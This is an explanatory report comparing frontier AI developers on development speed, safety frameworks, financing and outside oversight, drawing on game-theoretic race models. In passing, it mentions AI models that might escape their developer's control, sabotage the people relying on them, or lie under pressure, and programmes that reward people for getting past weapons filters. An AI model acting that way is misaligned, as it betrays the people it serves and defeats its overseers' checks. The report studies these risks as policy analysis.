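# How AI developers differ on speed, safety and external oversight

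## On what do AI developers differ?

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can afford to do this, and most that can are American or Chinese. Their leaders disagree in public about how fast to build stronger systems, how much to disclose about the risks, and whether outsiders should be able to inspect the work or stop it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favour of slowing down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The companies mostly can't be ranked on a single scale from reckless to careful, because a company's position can differ from one of these issues to the next.

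### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses and software developers. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a stock market listing, describes who will control the company. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will hold, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest equity investors, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026).

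OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. In February 2026 OpenAI was "mostly a consumer play", according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). It has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) reported that the company filed to go public in June.

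Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, is listed and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, depends on advertising even more, and Zuckerberg controls it through shares with extra votes. Microsoft earns its money from software and cloud computing. It trains its own models, but much of its influence in frontier AI comes from OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

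The maker of the chatbot Grok, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, is now a division of SpaceX, his listed rocket and satellite company. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. On October 4 Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, for "super intelligence", but gave no date (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put the AI segment's third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion, including revenue from Grok, the social network X and leases of computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which bring in billions. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it, and both rent computers from SpaceX, a rival.

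The remaining three matter here mostly because they publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Mistral is a private company in Paris that sells models and services to businesses and governments. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer and charges software developers for access to its models. Moonshot AI, a venture-backed start-up in Beijing, sells subscriptions and access to its Kimi models.

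### Where a developer can go fast or slow

The phrase "slowing down" is vague unless it specifies a stage of a model's development. The first stage is training, in which large clusters of computers spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the model works, the developer's own staff can start using it, often long before the public has heard of it. They may use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The developer can then open it to selected customers or testers, which is a limited release, and later to anyone who signs up or pays.

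In an ordinary general release, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights, the model's trained parameters, gives up that control. Users can run their own copies and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall those copies if it later changes its mind.

The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. Delaying a training run postpones the new capability for everyone, including the developer. Delaying the release of a finished model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but the developer still has it and may be using it to speed up research. A delayed release is therefore much more useful to people who mainly worry about misuse by the public than to those who fear that a model might escape its developer's control or that AI research will move too fast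 for humans to supervise.

There is also an argument against holding finished models back. If a company's unreleased models get far ahead of the ones it sells, the public has less time to adjust when they are released. OpenAI has long favoured "iterative deployment", releasing successive models so that society encounters each level of capability in turn. It restated this view in its April 2026 principles, as quoted in index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The strength of the argument depends on whether people learn to handle a risk by experiencing a milder version of it, which is plausible for fraud but much less so for irreversible failures.

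### Five questions to ask of each company

The most obvious difference is pace, meaning how quickly a company trains, uses and releases stronger models compared with how quickly it could. Altman has described pacing, the deliberate slowing of capabilities without stopping them, as progress that is "slower than it otherwise could be". Pace is hard to judge from outside because outsiders see when a model is released but rarely when the company could have released it. They also can't easily tell a delay for safety from a delay because the model was not ready.

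Developers also differ in what they have promised in writing. The main document is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can check a promise that specifies what would trigger action, but not a general promise to act responsibly. The company can generally rewrite either kind.

Disclosure is what a company tells others about its tests, failures and accidents, often in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. A developer that looks hard for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither, so the length of the list is poor evidence of which company's models are more dangerous.

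A fourth question is whether the company accepts outside inspection, and on what terms. Inspection differs from disclosure because an inspector may find something the company would have chosen to leave out.

The last difference is whether the company supports legally binding rules. In September 2026, OpenAI set out its support for mandatory national safety requirements, with common testing, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents, ABC News reported. Such support is hard for outsiders to interpret because a law can commit a company's rivals to precautions that it could not afford to take alone, but can also impose costs on smaller competitors. The latter is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape rules to suit themselves. The text of a particular bill is usually better evidence on this than a general statement in favour of regulation.

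A developer's openness to oversight does not necessarily predict its willingness to slow down. On the evidence available in late October 2026, Anthropic was unusually open to inspection but unwilling to slow down before other developers did. It has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading developers, and it was among the first to promise outside evaluators continuing access to its offices and systems. Yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that it did not intend to slow its development unless the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The prospectus is an imperfect guide to how Anthropic would act under pressure, because companies write prospectuses for investors,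 with lawyers' help, and have every reason to sound ordinary in them.

### What an overseer can do

External oversight means that people who do not work for the developer check its work and have some power to inspect, report on, delay or forbid it. Companies use the term loosely, and it can cover anything from an advisory panel to a regulator that can shut a project down, so it helps to ask what the overseer can do.

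| Power | What the overseer does | What the developer still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | Gives an opinion on plans or risks | Whether to ask, and whether to listen |
| Test | Runs its own trials on a model | Which version to supply, when, and for how long |
| See internal records | Reads logs, plans and incident reports, or questions staff | Which records stay out of bounds |
| Publish | Tells the public what it found | Often, which secrets to remove first |
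| Delay | Holds up a training run or a release for a time | What to do once the time runs out |
| Forbid | Stops the run or the release | Whether to change the plan or contest the order |

Advice alone barely counts as oversight. An overseer may hold any of the other powers without holding those listed above it. An academic with an ordinary subscription can test a released model and publish the results without seeing any internal records. An evaluator inside the company may read many internal records under an agreement that limits what it can disclose. A government can have the legal authority to forbid a release but lack the staff to judge whether it should.

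The strongest access now on offer is for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer much as employees do. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to Amodei's September 2026 proposal, which would give these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. This arrangement lets outsiders see much more, but does not by itself give them the power to stop anything.

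It also matters whether an overseer's power comes from a contract or from law, because a developer can decline to renew a contract with evaluators but can't revoke a legal power. A change of government might still end that power.

Some of the bodies that look most like overseers are part of the companies' own governance. According to Transformer, the OpenAI Foundation has a formal veto over new model releases, which grew out of agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But when OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company whose releases they could block. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee. Anthropic's trust is more independent of management, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But its main power is to choose directors, so it has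 no direct say over a particular model, and by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Where the split came from

OpenAI's 2018 charter contained both sides of the later argument over speed. The company worried that the last stretch of work on artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

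OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a rival was unusually specific for its time, but weak. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival deserved its help, it left the details to case-by-case agreements, and no outsider could enforce the promise. The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the offer to step aside, as index.vn noted. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

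Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. By Amodei's account, the group believed that models would keep improving, with almost no end in sight, as developers put more computing power into them, but that this would not teach the models what their values should be, so safety needed separate work. Anthropic's founders were thus at least as convinced as their former colleagues that ever larger models would work, and they meant to build them. Under its 2021 incorporation papers, quoted by Willison (2026), the company's purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. Later versions changed the goal to humanity's long-term benefit but still included developing advanced AI.

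On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, challenged the race more directly by publishing an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. Nine days later, the organisers clarified in Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they did not mean to halt all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

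The Future of Life Institute reported that more than 30,000 people had signed by September. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, as The Decoder noted, three researchers from DeepMind. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Musk, who had also signed, launched xAI in July 2023, before the six months had ended.

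## Why would a company race if it thinks racing is dangerous?

A company can sincerely think a race is dangerous and still have a reason to take part. If it stops alone, it loses whatever the winner stands to gain, its rivals carry on, and most of the danger remains. Musk was therefore not necessarily a hypocrite when he signed the pause letter and then launched xAI. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this problem. The models are crude, but they help clarify what would have to change before it would make sense for a company to slow down.

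### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that later writers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, the probability of disaster is 0.3.

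A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds a rival succeeding safely. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating its rival, if it badly wants the profits for itself or distrusts what the rival would do with a powerful AI.

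Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ, since it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the follower thinks of that result. So the follower has no reason to cut its precautions and overtake as long as

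s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

To see why the leader can't be safer, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower gets 0.3 if it lets the leader win, but nearly 0.4 if it wins by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.4. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower gains nothing by overtaking, because it gets 0.2 either way.

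Both teams would do better if the follower could bind itself not to compete, because the leader would then take full precautions. At enmity 0.5, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the leader has little reason to rely on an unenforceable promise, because once it had slowed down to be safe, the follower could overtake it and get nearly 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes this point more generally, using the same model to study a promise by AI companies to share out extreme profits. Before the teams know who is ahead, each one's expected payoff rises in direct proportion to the chance of avoiding disaster. They would therefore all gain from an enforceable agreement to be careful, but each would have reason to break an unenforceable one.

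The formula also explains why people who argue about slowing down spend so much time on how far behind Chinese developers are, because a bigger lead allows more safety.

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

A single lead of 0.2 is only one case. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average risk when each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill counts for a lot and recklessness gains a team little. For a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

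| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly because they make a close finish more likely. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. But if teams know only their own capability, and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

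The second, unexpected result is that the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut its precautions to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, the last two cases in the table can switch order, making it safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

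The information in the model concerns only who is ahead, so this is not an argument for secrecy about safety. A company can publish a method for making AI safer, or report how an AI system misbehaved, without revealing whether it is ahead. If the method lets a team get the same protection with a smaller loss of speed, it has the same effect in the model as making skill more important, which lowers the risk however much the teams know. System cards are a harder case because they usually combine safety findings, which can help everyone, with capability scores, which show competitors where they stand.

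### What the simple model leaves out

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and then the race ends. The model leaves out courts, regulators and customers, and teams can't respond to a rival's earlier choices. A little arithmetic is enough to add some of these factors to the worked example.

One possible remedy is to make companies liable for disasters. If a winner who causes a disaster has to pay a penalty as large as the prize, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 can choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. To overtake it, the follower would have to drop to 0.5, where it is as likely to pay the penalty as to win the prize, so it has nothing to gain. This works only if the company can still pay after the disaster and a court can still make it pay, which rules out the disasters that worry Armstrong and his co-authors most.

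A legal minimum for safety does not depend on what happens after a disaster. If a regulator can hold both teams to a safety level of at least 0.6, the follower can't catch up by going lower, so the leader can still win at almost 0.8 and ends up safer than the law requires. This assumes that the regulator can measure safety, which nobody can yet do well for frontier models.

Customers can discourage companies from cutting corners on safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in each of many rounds whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. They split the market in proportion to their speed, but if a team is caught ignoring the precautions, customers refuse its products and it earns nothing. The greater this risk, the less a team gains by cutting corners. The risk depends on somebody detecting unsafe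 work and customers caring about it, and neither is certain when the work happens inside a company before anything is on sale.

The result changes more when firms can revise their choices over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and firms pause to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.

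In the model, slowing down can be in a firm's interest even though it counts a disaster only as lost profit. The dispute over how large the risks are therefore matters, because a company that thinks the risk is small has no selfish reason to hold back. In the middle range, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, a believable announcement by one firm that it will slow down if the other does could lead both to slow down instead of racing. However, the model has only two firms, and five or ten would find it harder to watch one another.

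Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. But in a race run once, learning that a rival is close only leads a team to take more risks. When firms can respond to each other, they can also use that information to catch a rival that is secretly speeding up. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them can build a longer lead before its competitor reacts, so it is more tempted to cheat. Frontier developers are closer to this second situation, because they release one model after another and use new ones internally before the public sees them.

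*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the less hopeful conclusion that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Its players see coming second as infinitely bad, so no finite risk could outweigh it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. This milder assumption seems to fit companies better, since a software firm can make money with the second-best AI model. The harsher one may well fit governments that expect AI to decide a war.

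Racing also creates a danger that the 2013 model omits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so developers reach each new level knowing less about how to handle it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, included this effect in a model of three companies. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a single limit on capability research, chosen in their joint interest, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

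Companies in Gan's model go too fast because each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and because arriving sooner improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the finding that competition drives most of the speed comes partly from assuming that companies race hard. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. The other motives in the model are too weak to explain such a fast race, so Gan made the prize as attractive as needed to explain it.

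In Gan's model, if a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Audits that check safety without limiting speed do not slow the race in the model. Gan objected for this reason to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026.

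### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders justify competing by arguing that a careful company at the front can make the others more careful, an idea they call a "race to the top". Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. Other developers could adopt the safety techniques it published, responsible practices would attract talented people and push competitors to match those practices, and detailed public analyses of risk would help society oversee the industry.

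Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Zuckerberg, who opposes slowing down, also believes that markets reward safety.

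Amodei's argument contradicts the 2013 model's rule that safety can only lower a team's score. If precautions attract better researchers and more customers, they slow a company less than they appear to, and the benefits of some might even make up for the lost speed. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. It is less plausible for slowing down, because the company would give up its lead. Amodei does not rely on example alone to slow development, and the same essay proposes legislation that would limit its speed.

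Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better when the careful company leads, because a leader has more influence over the others, but that leading also speeds up the field. The strategy works less well for a company that is behind, but still to some extent. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy and that it has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

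Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how far each effect spreads. A faster frontier puts pressure on every competitor, but Anthropic's safety practices help only at companies that adopt them. Anthropic's founding also added a team to the race. Extra teams raise the danger in most versions of the 2013 model, and in Gan's model they make each company race harder. Neither model fairly tests Amodei's argument, though. Armstrong and his co-authors gave every team the same preferences, and Gan held spending on safety fixed, so no company in either model can persuade another to care more about safety.

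Some critics expect competition to undermine the race to the top. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that whoever is willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Secrecy is a particular problem for the race to the top because recruits, customers and journalists can only reward what they know about, so a company could match Anthropic on everything visible and still cut corners on its internal systems.

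Amodei's evidence comes mostly from private conversations that outsiders can't check, and a company that is "more interested" in a practice may not have adopted it. Even when two companies have the same practice, one may not have copied the other. Their models may have reached the same dangerous ability within the same few months, or a government may have asked both companies for the same thing.

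Copied details distinguish imitation from independent convergence better than similar timing does, especially if the details are arbitrary, such as an unusual threshold or a distinctive way of dividing up risks. Internal messages in which managers mention lost recruits or a competitor's policy would be better still. If recruitment drives the effect, the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic should change first, and before a new law or a public scandal gives every company the same reason to change. A fair count would include practices that nobody copied and cases where one company relaxed a safeguard and others followed.

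The embedded evaluators of September 2026 show how hard this can be to judge. Amodei proposed them and OpenAI also committed to them, so the idea clearly spread. It is less clear that the pressure came from recruits or customers. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI companies were moving quickly and irresponsibly. His warning set off an outpouring of concern, as Garfinkle (2026) described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. By the end of the month the White House accord also advocated steps similar to Amodei's. OpenAI might have agreed to some form of inspection even if Anthropic had proposed nothing.

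### The money at stake

The financial reward for AI companies is already large and growing quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. By then, however, its growth had slowed and it was making an operating loss again, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

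Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on future models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. Anthropic could lose revenue quickly if a competitor's model became clearly better, because about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. That makes it risky to stop development and keep selling existing models, even though doing so could be very profitable for a while.

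The company's own financial commitments are much harder to get out of. By early November it had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion alone is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over a long period. Tully noted that about 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals in the October prospectus was non-cancellable. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

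Under such contracts, a company has to pay for its computers whether or not it uses them, so a pause would cost it future revenue without reducing the bill. It could limit the loss by giving the spare capacity to customers or safety researchers, but unless its customers will keep paying for older models, it still needs new ones to cover what it owes. Anthropic chose to sign these contracts while warning about the dangers of speed, and they have made it more expensive for the company to act on its warnings.

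The pressure is not immediate, because Anthropic has enough money to survive a delay of some months. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market listing, by Tully's figures. It then raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price, and the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion. Investors at that valuation are betting on enormous growth, and a long slowdown would disappoint them. They can't easily force the company to move faster, since the founders' special share carries a majority in most votes, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff whose pay includes stock.

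Anthropic's competitors are raising money on the same scale. SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, CBS News noted. Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Each round gives the other companies reason to expect faster competition, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range that expectation is enough to keep a race going.

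OpenAI appears to be the exception, because it put off its listing and gave safety as the reason. On September 11, days after Coxon's resignation, Altman told *Fortune* that going public then would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety." Altman added that the company felt no pressure to list, and it ruled out 2026, according to Garfinkle. A listing would have added public shareholders to those with a stake in OpenAI's growth, so it makes some sense to avoid one while the company works out how much it might need to slow down.

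OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. In late June, more than two months before the alarm over safety, it was considering delaying its IPO to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In September the company was trying to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on December 1 that investors had shown less interest than the company hoped, and that it had cut the target to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

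Safety concerns may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to postpone its listing, but they can't fully explain it, because the company was considering a delay before the alarm began. Postponing a listing also doesn't slow research by itself. OpenAI can keep training models with private money, although the smaller funding round may leave it with less to spend than it had planned.

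## What have developers promised in writing?

In most models of the AI race, every company would gain if they could all bind themselves in advance to be careful. Safety frameworks are the closest frontier developers have come to doing this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published frameworks.

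Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these voluntary policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. But the companies still set the thresholds and choose most of the safeguards.

### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a short list of risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities that would make ordinary safeguards inadequate for a model.

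The developer then tests new models to see how close they are to the threshold. These tests can only be approximate, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Evaluators might instead measure how well a model answers a virologist's practical questions, then judge how much those answers would help an attacker.

If a model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards ready. Some, such as filters that block dangerous answers, limit what users can do. Others protect the model's weights from theft, since a thief could remove the filters. Someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and the framework should state what happens if they are not. The developer might delay the release, stop training, or carry on and explain why.

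A company that never has to stop may have excellent safeguards. It may also have set its thresholds too high, tested its models too gently, or changed the wording when a model came close to a threshold.

### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and AI that automates research. Anthropic sets two thresholds for weapons.

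A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. For the novel weapons threshold, Anthropic imagines a better-equipped team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to replace an expert whom the team would otherwise need to recruit from a few hundred people in the world, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

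Neither threshold has a specific test or pass mark. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they could miss new dangers or trigger too early. Its experts now weigh the available evidence and present their conclusions in a Risk Report, which the company promises to publish every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

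At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters on dangerous questions and answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security for the weights. At the threshold for novel weapons, it promises to apply protections at least this strong across more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

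Anthropic recommends considerably more than this to the industry. Once a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to reliably get past the filters or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level designed to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic says it expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons, but makes no such statement about novel ones.

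Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to become as good at finding holes in its weapons filters as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated attack system with five months of results from rewarding people for breaking its biological weapons filters. This promise is much easier to check than a general promise to be robust, although Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself.

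Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create.

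The policy doesn't automatically stop training or release if the weapons safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic has promised to maintain the safeguards and report noteworthy departures from the ones it has described, but it can report them after they happen. Reaching a weapons threshold doesn't automatically trigger an outside review either. Anthropic must complete a full external review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

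### How the frameworks compare

The table covers Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026. It also covers the frameworks that Meta published in February 2025 and xAI published in August 2025.

| Developer | Risks covered | Does internal use count? | Who has the final say? | Is a halt promised? | What may outsiders check? |
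| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Yes, Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and trust in some cases | Only in certain competitive situations | Nearly complete Risk Reports, in some cases |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Yes, at the higher of two thresholds | Company leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendation | Yes, at the higher threshold, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Whatever OpenAI asks them to test |
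| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and misaligned AI | Yes, for automated research | An internal governance body | Broad release waits for that body's approval | Whatever Google involves them in |
| Meta (2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes, with tight limits on who can use a dangerous model | Senior managers | Yes, at its "critical" threshold | No guaranteed review |
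| xAI (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Its numerical limits apply to deployment | xAI itself | Only an emergency shutdown of a running system | No guaranteed review |

At all five companies, insiders decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Google requires its internal body to approve a safety case before a broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes a tougher security standard in the April revision but calls the new section on governance thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders. Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", so it mostly decides for itself when to involve them.

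xAI's 2025 framework was unusual in setting numerical targets. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider could check figures like these fairly easily, but the honesty target still allowed a model to lie often.

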